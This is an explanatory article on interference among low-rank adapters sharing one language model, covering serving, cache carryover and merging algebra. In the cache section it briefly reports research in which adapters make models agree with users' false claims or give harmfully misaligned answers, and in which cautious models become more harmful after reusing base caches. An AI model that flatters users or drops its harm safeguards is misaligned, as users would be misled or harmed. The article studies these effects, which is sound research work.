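# Interference among many low-rank adapters sharing one language model

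## What does it mean for many adapters to share one model?

A low-rank adapter (LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation) is a small trained addition to a large language model that changes how the model behaves without changing its original weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), from Microsoft, introduced the method, which takes less computing than retraining the whole model for every new use. Because each adapter is small and leaves the model unchanged, many adapters can share one model, such as one for medical questions, another for French, and others that give the model a particular character or set of values. These adapters can disturb one another, which researchers call interference. The practical question is how many adapters with different values or personas one model can hold before their behaviours mix.

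### The base model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It represents each token in its context with an activation, which is a long list of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer transforms the activations from the layer below and passes them up. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

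An activation of 4,096 numbers corresponds to an arrow in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular pattern across the numbers, and an activation can extend far along some directions and hardly at all along others.

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying an activation h by a weight matrix W₀ gives a new list, W₀h, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of h. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, sets the numbers in these matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning then adjusts all of them for a new purpose, which produces a second model as large as the first. LoRA instead freezes them and attaches adapters to the frozen pretrained model, which is called the base model.

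### What an adapter adds

LoRA adds an update ΔW = BA to a chosen weight matrix W₀, so the output for an activation h becomes W₀h + BAh. The input factor A has r rows, where r is the rank, a small number such as 8 or 16. Multiplying h by A gives r numbers, each measuring how far h points along one input direction. The output factor B has r columns, each an output direction, and the r numbers determine how much of each column is added to the output. A rank-1 adapter therefore measures the activation along one direction and adds a multiple of one direction to the output. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "read" for the input side and "write" for the output side.

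Hu and colleagues initialize A with random numbers and B with zeros, so a new adapter changes nothing at first. They also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, so that roughly the same training settings work when the rank changes. The formulas below include that constant in B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices A and B each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or one 128th of the full matrix. An adapter usually covers several such matrices in every layer. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts about 3 million numbers in a rank-1 adapter that covers every weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen times as many, which is still under one percent of the model.

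Very low ranks are often enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, its accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64. But Thinking Machines found that with larger training sets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly than high-rank ones.

The individual rows of A and columns of B have no fixed meaning. Li and colleagues point out that BA equals (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R, so two training runs can produce different factors but the same update. The update does fix the subspace spanned by the rows of A and the subspace spanned by the columns of B, so comparisons between adapters usually concern these subspaces.

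Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, like north and east, so that moving along one involves no movement along the other. If each direction is written as a list of numbers, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. Subspaces often overlap partially, and Hu and colleagues measured this with a score that runs from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete overlap. Orthogonality matters for adapters because an adapter adds nothing to an activation h that is orthogonal to all the adapter's input directions, since Ah is then zero and so is BAh.

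### Four ways of using a collection

An operator with a set of adapters for one base model can use them in four ways, each with its own effective weight matrix. In the table, Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the factors of adapter i, and N is the number of adapters.

| Way of use | Effective weights | What it takes for N adapters to coexist |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | W₀ + BᵢAᵢ, for one i at a time | All N fit in storage, and each works when it is the active one |
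| Summing | W₀ + Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ | Each still does its job while all the others act on the same token |
| Merging | W₀ + M(B₁A₁, B₂A₂, …), where M is a fixed rule such as the average (1/N) Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ | A single update preserves N behaviours |
| Routing | W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ(h) BᵢAᵢ, with weights gᵢ that depend on the input | The rule picks suitable adapters, and those it picks together do not clash |

Swapping is the simplest arrangement. Hu and colleagues describe subtracting one adapter's BA from the weights and adding another's. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, part of a software library's documentation, describes a model that holds several adapters in memory, with one active and the rest disabled. A server can also apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch. In an example from Hugging Face's *LoRA*, English sentences go through the base model alone, while French and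 German sentences each go through their own adapter. This is still swapping, because each request uses at most one adapter at a time. Idle adapters don't affect the calculation, although changing adapters mid-conversation can leave traces of the earlier one in the key-value cache, the model's stored record of earlier tokens.

When adapters are summed, every adapter acts on every token at full strength. Zhang and Zhou (2025) show in *Unraveling LoRA Interference* that with two adapters, the layer's output for an activation h₁ from the first adapter's task also includes B₂A₂h₁, a crosstalk term from the second adapter, which was trained for a different task.

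Merging combines adapters into one fixed update, so the operator can no longer turn them on or off separately. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (Su, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, which averages the adapters and multiplies the result by a scaling factor. Without that factor, averaging ten adapters leaves each at a tenth of its strength. The average can also be weighted, as in Hugging Face's example of two adapters at 0.7 and 0.3. TIES is one of the more selective rules. It discards the smallest entries of each update, uses a vote to decide whether each remaining position should go up or down, and combines only the entries that agree with the result.

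The line between summing and merging adapters is not sharp. Task arithmetic, a common method, uses W₀ + λ Σᵢ BᵢAᵢ, which is the full sum when λ is 1 and the average when λ is 1/N. Zhang and Zhou call even the full sum a merged model. Engineers also use "merging" for folding a single adapter into the base weights to save time, which doesn't combine adapters with each other.

Routing makes the combination of adapters depend on the input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that reweights adapters for each input and merges a selected set of 20, giving unrelated ones weights near zero. Other routers choose separately for each token or layer. Li and colleagues note that routing leaves the adapters intact but requires an extra mechanism that must run whenever the model does.

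"Coexist" therefore means something different in each row of the table, so a number of adapters is meaningful only if we also say how they are used. Hu and colleagues calculate that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 takes about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. That figure applies to swapping adapters, and it does not show that 100 adapters could all be active at once or that one merged update could preserve 100 behaviours.

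### Value adapters

A value adapter is an adapter trained to give the model a particular set of values, preferences or character traits. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, trained one adapter for each of the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. They used pairs of advice in which only one piece strongly expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that piece. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained separate adapters for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness and then merged them. *PLURAL* (2026) used country-specific adapters of rank 16.

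A small invented example shows what is at stake. The question is whether a person may lie to protect somebody else from harm, and a developer has trained three adapters for the same base model:

- Adapter U is utilitarian and judges acts by their consequences. It answers yes, provided the lie prevents more harm than it causes.
- Adapter D is deontological and judges acts by duties. It answers no, because lying breaks a duty whatever the result.
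- Adapter V follows virtue ethics and looks to the character of the person who acts. It weighs honesty against care for the person in danger, and may come down on either side.

The answers of U and V follow the accounts of those positions in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models. Training can at least partly produce such differences. In *MoralReason* (2025), a base model scored 0.586 for alignment with virtue ethics and 0.207 for both deontology and utilitarianism on dilemmas unlike those used in training. Reinforcement learning towards deontology raised the deontological score to 0.657. A separate model trained towards utilitarianism fell to 0.014 on deontology and 0.022 on virtue ethics. Training towards virtue ethics did not improve alignment with it, probably because the base model already leaned that way. If the same holds for the three adapters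 here, V would change the base model's answers little, while U and D would have to change them a lot.

With swapping, the operator loads D and gets D's refusal. With summing, the model is pushed towards yes, no and "it depends" at the same time, and the formula doesn't determine which prevails. An unscaled average applies the same pushes at a third of the strength. Routing is harder here than for most task adapters, because a question about lying doesn't show which moral outlook the answer should take in the way that a question in French shows that it needs the French adapter. The user or the operator has to supply that information. Poole and Jahanbakhsh get it from a questionnaire. They multiply the importance of each value to the user by its relevance to the query, and steer the response by the two values with the highest products. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real conversations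 with chatbots, they found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

### What counts as interference

Interference is any change in an adapter's behavior caused by the presence or earlier use of another adapter. The change is always measured against the same adapter used alone on the same base model. Discussions of interference often conflate three complaints that require different tests.

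An adapter may lose its own skill when combined with others. Zhang and Zhou trained adapters for eight language-understanding tasks on RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model. The adapters averaged 88.05 on their own tasks when used alone, but 70.04 when combined by task arithmetic. The loss varied widely between tasks. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 68.75 to 18.57, while the score for recognising positive and negative reviews fell only from 96.33 to 87.16. In the moral example, D's firm no would shift towards whatever the base model would have answered without D.

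One adapter may also change how another behaves, with or without reducing its skill. D might still answer no but start to justify the answer by counting up harms, as U would. A test that records only yes or no would miss the change. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a different change in behaviour, in which merging brings back traces of step-by-step reasoning, and attributes it to conflicts in the network's final layers. Changed behaviour is the main concern for value adapters, because they are meant to make the model answer in a particular way and there may be no correct answer to score.

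Finally, combining adapters may harm the base model's general ability, including abilities that none of the adapters was meant to change. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a plain merge of four adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.707 to 0.603. A single adapter can also damage general ability by itself, so the damage counts as interference only where the combination does more harm than its members do alone. A defective adapter can also distort the measurement. When one of the four was defective, the loss on GSM8K grew from 10.5 percentage points to 21.7. Task arithmetic with λ at 0.5, which halves every update, brought accuracy with the four sound adapters back to 0.705. This suggests that much of the harm came from the size of the combined update, but halving the updates may also weaken the behaviour each adapter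 was meant to provide.

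## Do adapters interfere when only one is active at a time?

With swapping, idle adapters cannot interfere with the active one, however many are stored, because the effective weights W₀ + BᵢAᵢ do not depend on them. This holds only if the weights underneath adapter i are W₀ and anything the model has stored from earlier in the conversation was also produced with adapter i. Changing adapters mid-conversation usually breaks the second condition.

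### How many adapters a server can hold

Memory and speed limit how many adapters a system can swap between. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) described an early system that could serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor (GPU). The system keeps every adapter in main memory and copies to the GPU only those needed for the current batch of requests, so the size of main memory limits how many adapters it can store. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B would take about 96 megabytes at two bytes per number, so a terabyte of main memory would hold roughly ten thousand of them.

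Far fewer adapters fit on the GPU at once. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how adapters in existing systems compete for GPU memory with the base weights and the key-value cache. Sheng and colleagues' system divides this memory into equal pages, and one factor of a rank-16 adapter takes up as many pages as the cached keys of 16 tokens in one layer. Each loaded adapter therefore leaves slightly less room for caching conversations.

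Using many adapters in one batch also slows the server down. W₀h uses the same matrix for every request, so the server can compute it for the whole batch together. But as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out, the users' different adapters don't fit into that shared multiplication. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown for a batch of 256 requests. Going from 8 to 128 different adapters raised the time per generation step from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds on Llama-3.2-3B, and from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds on Mistral-7B. Some of the slowdown was avoidable, because the standard software reserves enough GPU work for all 256 requests for each adapter, even when only a few requests use that adapter. With 128 adapters, a tighter limit cut the adapters' share of the computing time by about 28%.

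None of this changes what an adapter does, but compressing adapters to save space can. *LoRAForge* (2026) reduces the ranks of trained adapters and reports 1.59 and 1.92 times the usual token throughput on two kinds of hardware. The paper notes that an earlier method compresses each adapter separately instead of dividing one budget among them. With a shared budget, adding an adapter could reduce the rank available to the others, so inactive adapters could affect the active one.

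### Restoring the base weights

Hu and colleagues proposed removing an adapter by subtracting its update from the weights. This restores W₀ in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, adding an update of 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again, because 1 is the closest number to 1.003 that the format can represent. Subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996, so the next adapter is added to a base weight that has changed.

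There seem to be no published measurements of how far weights drift over many swaps. The operator can easily avoid drift by reloading W₀ from an untouched copy. Sheng and colleagues' system never changes W₀. For speed, it computes BᵢAᵢh separately and adds the result to W₀h. *LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same precaution with the key-value cache. When an adapter changes, it rebuilds the cached numbers from stored base values, so errors from successive changes do not accumulate.

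### Swapping in the middle of a conversation

The key-value cache causes a larger problem. For each token, every attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares the newest token's query with every earlier token's key. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the output. Earlier tokens' keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them.

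Adapters often cover the matrices that produce keys and values. Leaving out an adjustment for the token's position, the model stores these two lists for a token t with activation hₜ:

- key: W_K hₜ + B_K A_K hₜ
- value: W_V hₜ + B_V A_V hₜ

The second term in each line comes from whichever adapter was active when the model processed the token. Suppose a conversation begins with the utilitarian adapter U from the earlier example, and the operator then switches to the deontological adapter D:

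1. The model reads the user's first question with U active, and stores keys and values that contain U's terms.
2. It writes an answer and stores keys and values for those tokens too, again with U's terms.
3. The operator removes U and loads D. The weights are now exactly those of D alone, but the cache has not changed.
4. The user asks another question. D's queries now match against keys that U helped to compute, and the layer adds U's values to the activations of the new tokens.
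5. The next layer computes its keys and values for the new tokens from those activations, so U's influence also enters cache entries made after the swap.

U can affect the cache even if it doesn't modify the key and value matrices. An adapter on any part of a layer changes that layer's output, and the layers above compute their keys and values from this output. The table shows the effect of adapting each part of a single layer. The feed-forward network processes each token separately after attention.

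| Adapted part | Cache in the same layer | Cache in the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Unchanged | Changed |
| Key | Keys changed | Changed |
| Value | Values changed | Changed |
| Attention output | Unchanged | Changed |
| Feed-forward network | Unchanged | Changed |

An adapter leaves the cache unchanged only if it modifies just the last layer, which has no layers above it to affect, and does not modify the key and value matrices there. Typical adapters modify many layers and so change most of the cache.

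U's answer also remains in the conversation as text. That text would be part of D's input even if the model recomputed the whole cache, and it could affect D's next answer just as the same words written by a person could. To measure the cache's own effect, an experiment has to keep the text fixed and change only the adapter that computed the cache.

### How much the cache carries over

Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They changed an adapter in the last layer, then ran the same token through the updated model with two caches, one recomputed with the new adapter and one left over from the old. The most likely next token differed in 8.0% to 17.3% of comparisons across six combinations of text length and number of conversations, and in 35.4% in a stress test with 100 updates. The comparison isolates the effect of the cache well, but the updates were random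 numbers and the texts were random tokens. The results therefore show that an outdated cache can change the output, but can't be used to predict how often this would happen with two trained adapters.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested whether several trained adapters could share one cache of the same prompt, which would save the time of processing the prompt separately for each adapter. He trained two rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-1.7B, one for school mathematics and one for answering questions about supplied passages. The model processed all but the last token of the prompt with both adapters off, then processed the last token and generated the answer with one adapter on.

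| Task | Base model alone | Adapter with its own cache | Adapter with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 8.4 | 54.4 | 49.8 |
| Questions on 2,000 tokens of text, F1 | 42.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions on 8,000 tokens of text, F1 | 43.3 | 72.5 | 67.9 |

F1 is a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one. With the borrowed cache, the adapters lost 4.5 to 6.6 points but kept most of their advantage over the base model. The loss in mathematics is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 8.8 points. Answers were also longer, and 30% reached the limit of 160 tokens, compared with 15% normally. With a limit of 320 tokens the loss was 3.0 points, and a second adapter trained from a different random start lost 0.8. Neither of these smaller losses was clearly different from zero.

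Letting the adapter read more of the prompt did not reliably help. On another set of mathematics problems, the adapter lost 1.0 point when it read only the last token and 3.8 points when it read the whole question, although the difference could be due to chance. The borrowed cache in these experiments lacked the active adapter's contribution, but it didn't contain another adapter's. A cache left by a different adapter could do more harm, but Rajput did not test this.

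Both of his adapters taught skills. Values and personas may behave differently, according to Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*. They trained rank-32 adapters for 12 behaviours on three models with between four and eight billion parameters, and then exchanged caches between each base model and its adapted versions. The behaviours fall into three groups:

- Conventions govern the form of an answer, such as always writing in German or without capital letters.
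- Dispositions include agreeing with a user's false claims, and broadly harmful attitudes that a model picks up from training on bad medical or financial advice.
- Capabilities are skills such as extracting structured records from text or transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian words.

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred through the cache. In one test, the base Qwen2.5 model received the German adapter's cache of an English prompt, then processed the last prompt token and wrote the whole answer without any adapter. It answered in German 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the learning rate used to train the adapter. Training on bad medical advice made 7.2% of an adapted model's answers misaligned. The base model gave no misaligned answers without that model's cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the cache throughout. Most capabilities did not transfer.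 For example, the cache never enabled the base model to extract the records correctly.

The reverse exchange had matching effects. Adapted models that read the base model's cache mostly lost their conventions and dispositions but kept more of their capabilities. Loading a value adapter mid-conversation may therefore cause two problems, because the cache lacks that adapter's contribution and still contains the previous adapter's.

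Training at a higher learning rate helps an adapter keep its behaviour when it reads a cache computed without it. At Loos and Eberle's standard learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the German adapter stopped answering in German when it read the base model's cache. At 10⁻⁴ it answered in German 64% of the time, and at 2 × 10⁻⁴ 86% of the time. But even adapters trained at these higher rates left a cache that made the base model answer in German. If one such adapter followed another, the second might show its own behaviour strongly while the first still had some influence. Loos and Eberle exchanged caches only between a base model and one adapter, so their results don't show which of two adapters would prevail.

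They also found that most of the effect comes from a few positions: tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the markers that separate the speakers' turns, and especially the last token before the answer. After a swap between turns, the new adapter processes the markers around the user's next message afresh. On Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt in the experiment, almost all of the shift in conventions and dispositions came from the markers after the user's message, so a swap before a new message might carry over little. On Qwen2.5, several behaviours, including two of the three kinds of misalignment, had already shifted during the system prompt, which stays in the cache for the whole conversation. All of these tests used a single question and answer. In a longer conversation, the cache would also contain the markers and answers of every earlier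 turn.

A method for faster serving provides further evidence that an adapter still affects a model's output after it is removed. Li, Wang and colleagues switch an adapter off partway through an answer, keep the cache, and let the base model finish. On medical exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy when they removed the adapter after the first generation step, which skipped 92% of the adapter's work during the answer. Leaving the adapter out while the model processed the prompt reduced accuracy much more. Across four tasks and two models, the full system lowered accuracy by an average of 2.89% relative to using the adapter throughout. This figure is favourable because the system times the removal to protect accuracy, and removing the adapter early did more harm in mathematics and science.

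This seems to conflict with Loos and Eberle's finding that capabilities stay in the weights, but they deliberately chose capabilities the base model struggled with. A base model that already knows some medicine may need the adapter mainly to set the direction of the answer, which the cache can preserve.

The same mechanism can remove desirable behaviour. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Loos and Eberle cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in which most of those tested became more harmful when they reused their base models' caches. An operator who loads a cautious adapter partway through a conversation therefore can't assume the model will respond as cautiously as it did in testing.

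### A reported 23-point penalty

Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, report much larger losses from changing adapters. In their main experiment, a model works on school mathematics, then strict formatting instructions, and finally TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, keeping its cache throughout. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 58.4% with an empty history and 35.1% after the two earlier tasks. Accuracy after those tasks was 58.1% with AURA, their proposed training method, which penalises a new adapter for writing in the same directions as earlier ones.

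The difference is a drop of 23.3 percentage points on one alignment benchmark, or about 40% of the original score, though the paper describes it as a 23.3% penalty on alignment benchmarks. Das and Roy attribute the drop to features of the earlier tasks that remain in the model's stored state and interfere with the new adapter.

The experiment does not establish this cause, because the two conditions differ in more than the cache. With an empty history, the model's context contains only the TruthfulQA question. In the other condition, it also contains pages of mathematics and formatting exercises, and long, irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when the adapter does not change. The experiment lacks a condition that keeps the earlier text but recomputes its cache with the final adapter. Any loss of accuracy in that condition would come from the text, and any further loss with the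 old cache would come from the earlier adapters.

AURA's recovery is the best evidence for Das and Roy's explanation. That model also had the earlier tasks in its history, so one might expect it to do worse too if the text alone made the questions harder. But AURA trains a different final adapter, which may have become less sensitive to distracting text in general. The recovery shows that the training helped in this setting, but not that it removed a residue from the cache.

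It is also unclear whether the experiment involved swapping at all. Das and Roy introduce the problem as one of swapping adapters, but their training procedure keeps earlier adapters frozen and active while a new one trains. If the earlier adapters were also active during testing, the model was summing adapters, and this caused some of the loss. Another of their results raises the same doubt. In a chain of five tasks without AURA, accuracy on the first task, mathematics, fell from 98% to 68% as the model learned the other four. Training new adapters cannot make a frozen adapter worse when it runs alone on a fresh prompt, so either the later adapters were also active or the test included a history from other tasks. The 23.3 points are therefore a poor estimate of the loss from a simple swap.

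### What a clean swap requires

The general solution is to recompute the cache by running the entire conversation through the model again after loading D. This gives the same state as if D had been active from the start. Huang and colleagues timed this for a 3-billion-parameter model on a powerful GPU. It took 41 milliseconds for 2,048 tokens, 919 milliseconds for 32,700 tokens, and about 4.5 seconds for 32 conversations of 8,192 tokens each.

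They also developed a much faster method for adapters that change only the last layer and whose input factors for keys and values stay fixed when the adapter changes. For each token, the server stores W_K hₜ, which comes from the base model, and A_K hₜ, a list of only r numbers. When the adapter changes, the server computes the new key as W_K hₜ + B_K A_K hₜ, using the new B_K, and computes values the same way. It then runs the latest token through the last layer again. This took about 18 milliseconds for 32,700 tokens, and 66 milliseconds for the 32 conversations.

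Huang and colleagues prove that the result matches a full recomputation in exact arithmetic, though real hardware introduces small rounding differences. The proof assumes that the layers below the last are unchanged, that the model's computation is deterministic, and that earlier tokens influence later ones only through the cache. Huang and colleagues designed the method for successive versions of one adapter, but the same algebra would apply to U and D if both met the restrictions and had the same input factors.

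Most value adapters would not meet these conditions. If the input factors differ, the server can store hₜ itself, which takes more memory. If an adapter also changes earlier layers, the server has to recompute everything from the lowest adapted layer upwards, which means the whole model if the adapter starts in the first layer. Huang and colleagues did not test how well an adapter confined to the last layer learns a task.

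Another solution is to train adapters to work with the base model's cache. Rajput describes Activated LoRA, in which an adapter becomes active only after a particular phrase in the prompt. The base model processes everything before that phrase, so different adapters can share that part of the cache without a mismatch. However, the cache entries for the adapter's answer are computed with the adapter active, so the base model would have to reprocess the answer before another adapter could continue from a cache computed by the base model alone.

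A server that keeps caches for reuse also has to record which adapter produced each one, because identical text gives different keys and values under different adapters. Even if the server recomputes the entire cache, the text of the conversation stays the same. If U has already produced an answer that calls a protective lie acceptable, D receives it as the assistant's own earlier statement and may generate answers consistent with it. To remove that influence, the operator has to delete U's answers from the conversation or start a new one.

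## Why do two adapters disturb each other when both are active?

When two adapters are summed, each adds a crosstalk term to the output for the other's inputs. Algebraically, this term also depends on the activations, so keeping the two adapters in orthogonal subspaces, as researchers often do, is not enough to prevent it.

### The crosstalk term

Take one layer with base weights W₀ and two summed adapters, and let h₁ be an activation from adapter 1's task. Multiplying out gives

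(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first part on the right is the layer's output with adapter 1 alone. The second part, B₂A₂h₁, is the crosstalk term that Zhang and Zhou identified. The layer adds this term whether or not h₁ belongs to adapter 2's task.

When N adapters are active, an input meant for adapter i also receives contributions from the other N − 1 adapters, which add up to Σⱼ≠ᵢ BⱼAⱼhᵢ. Scaling all the adapters down by the same factor shrinks this crosstalk and the intended contribution in the same proportion.

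### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Three different conditions might be meant when somebody says that two adapters are separate:

- Orthogonal output factors, B₁ᵀB₂ = 0. The adapters write in directions at right angles to each other.
- Orthogonal input factors, A₁A₂ᵀ = 0. The adapters read along directions at right angles to each other.
- No response to the other task, A₂h₁ = 0. Adapter 2 measures nothing in the activations of adapter 1's task.

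Orthogonality of the factors concerns only the two adapters, whereas A₂h₁ = 0 also involves the data. The difference matters because a common test of separation is the inner product of the two updates, which multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. In terms of the factors, it is

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr(A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂) = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If either B₁ᵀB₂ or A₁A₂ᵀ is zero, the whole expression is zero. The activation h₁ appears nowhere in it, so a zero inner product cannot guarantee that B₂A₂h₁ is zero. Only A₂h₁ = 0 guarantees that, whatever B₂ contains.

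For example, suppose both adapters have rank 1. Let A₁ = [1, 0, 0], B₁ = (1, 0, 0)ᵀ and h₁ = (1, 0.5, 0). Then A₁h₁ = 1, and adapter 1 adds (1, 0, 0) to the output. If A₂ = [0, 1, 0], the input factors are orthogonal, since A₁A₂ᵀ = 0, but A₂h₁ = 0.5 because h₁ has a component along A₂. The effect on the output depends on B₂. The first two rows of the table use this A₂ with different output factors, and the other two also change A₂.

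| Which factors are orthogonal | A₂ | B₂ᵀ | A₁A₂ᵀ | B₁ᵀB₂ | Inner product of updates | Crosstalk on h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | [0, 1, 0] | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Input only | [0, 1, 0] | (−2, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Output only | [1, 0, 0] | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Neither, but A₂h₁ = 0 | [0.5, −1, 0] | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) |

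In the first row, both pairs of factors are orthogonal, but the crosstalk is still as large as adapter 1's own contribution. In the second row, the crosstalk completely cancels that contribution, even though the inner product of the updates is zero. In the last row, the adapters overlap on both sides, but adapter 1's output on h₁ is undisturbed.

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about methods that separate only the input factors. It measures interference by the inner product of the adapters' outputs, h₁ᵀA₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂h₁. Making the input factors orthogonal does not constrain the middle part, B₁ᵀB₂. In the second row this inner product is −1.

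If the adapters' output factors are orthogonal, adapter 2 adds nothing along the directions in which adapter 1 writes, whatever the activation. It therefore can't directly cancel adapter 1's contribution within the layer, and that contribution remains in the output at full size. But the crosstalk still changes the layer's output in other directions, as in the first and third rows, and later layers may read those directions too.

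### Can an adapter ignore another task's activations?

The condition A₂h₁ = 0 is hard to satisfy because a task produces many different activations. Zhang and Zhou collect a sample of them as the rows of a matrix H₁, so the condition becomes A₂H₁ᵀ = 0. They found that H₁ typically has full rank in RoBERTa-large, so each additional sample adds a new direction. Once the samples span the whole space, the condition holds only if A₂ is all zeros, in which case the adapter has no effect.

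The response can still be made small. The squared size of A₂H₁ᵀ is proportional to tr(A₂SA₂ᵀ), where S is the covariance matrix of task 1's activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Adapter 2 therefore responds weakly to task 1 if it reads along directions in which those activations barely vary. Zhang and Zhou's training method, OSRM, initializes adapters to read along such directions.

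Random input factors give no such protection. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) freezes each A at its random starting values, shows that the resulting updates are approximately orthogonal with high probability, and concludes that the expected interference is negligible. But a random set of r orthogonal directions in a d-dimensional space captures on average r/d of the squared length of any activation, whichever task it comes from. A frozen random A₂ therefore has no built-in tendency to respond less to task 1 than to task 2. In the paper's tests, merged adapters of this kind performed nearly as well as separate ones, so the remaining crosstalk may do little damage on those tasks, but the near-orthogonality of the updates does not explain why.

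A mathematics adapter and a French adapter usually receive different inputs, so in principle each could ignore the other's. Value adapters can't rely on this, because several of them should respond to the same question. The utilitarian adapter U and the deontological adapter D from the earlier example should both respond to a question about lying, and in the first layer they modify, both receive the same activation h. If A_D h were zero there, D would do nothing in that layer. It follows from the algebra, not from an experiment, that whenever U and D both respond to a question in a layer, each adds to the other's output, whatever input directions they use.

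### Adding the factors separately

Everything so far assumes that the operator adds the complete updates, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Some merging procedures instead add the input factors and the output factors separately and then multiply the results, which keeps the merged adapter at rank r. This creates two additional products:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are called cross terms. Each combines one adapter's input directions with the other's output directions, a pairing that neither adapter learned. Crosstalk, by contrast, comes from a complete adapter acting on the wrong input. Multiplying the sum of N output factors by the sum of N input factors gives N² products, of which N are the original updates and N² − N are cross terms. Two adapters have 2 cross terms, and ten have 90.

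In the first row of the example, adding the complete updates gave (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0) on h₁. Adding the factors separately gives (A₁ + A₂)h₁ = 1.5, which B₁ + B₂ maps to (1.5, 3, 0). Most of the difference comes from B₂A₁h₁ = (0, 2, 0), in which adapter 1's input direction triggers adapter 2's output. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mostly Reading* that orthogonal updates do not prevent this, because the orthogonality applies to the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, not to B₁A₂.

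Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Merging LoRAs Like Playing LEGO*, show how separate averaging can damage an adapter even when nothing conflicts with it. They took adapters for Llama-2-7B and averaged each with a copy of itself whose rows of A and columns of B were in a different order. Both versions compute the same update. Across seven tasks the average score nevertheless fell from 69.73 to 65.18, and on one of them, QNLI, it fell from 77.25 to 60.44. If P is the matrix that reorders the rows, the average works out as

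½(B + BPᵀ) · ½(A + PA) = ½BA + ¼(BPA + BPᵀA)

Half of the original update remains, along with two products that pair inputs with the wrong outputs. The lower scores therefore reflect both the weaker update and the mismatched products.

Their second experiment compares averaging the A and B factors separately with keeping them side by side. They added one extra rank to a shared adapter for each of two tasks, and each version averaged 86.71 on its own task. The average fell to 81.31 with both extra ranks kept intact, and to 55.49 with the two averaged into one. Stacking A₁ on top of A₂ and placing B₁ beside B₂ reproduces B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ exactly but doubles the rank. The 5.40-point drop is therefore closer to the effect of having both additions active, while the 31.22-point drop includes the effects of averaging the factors.

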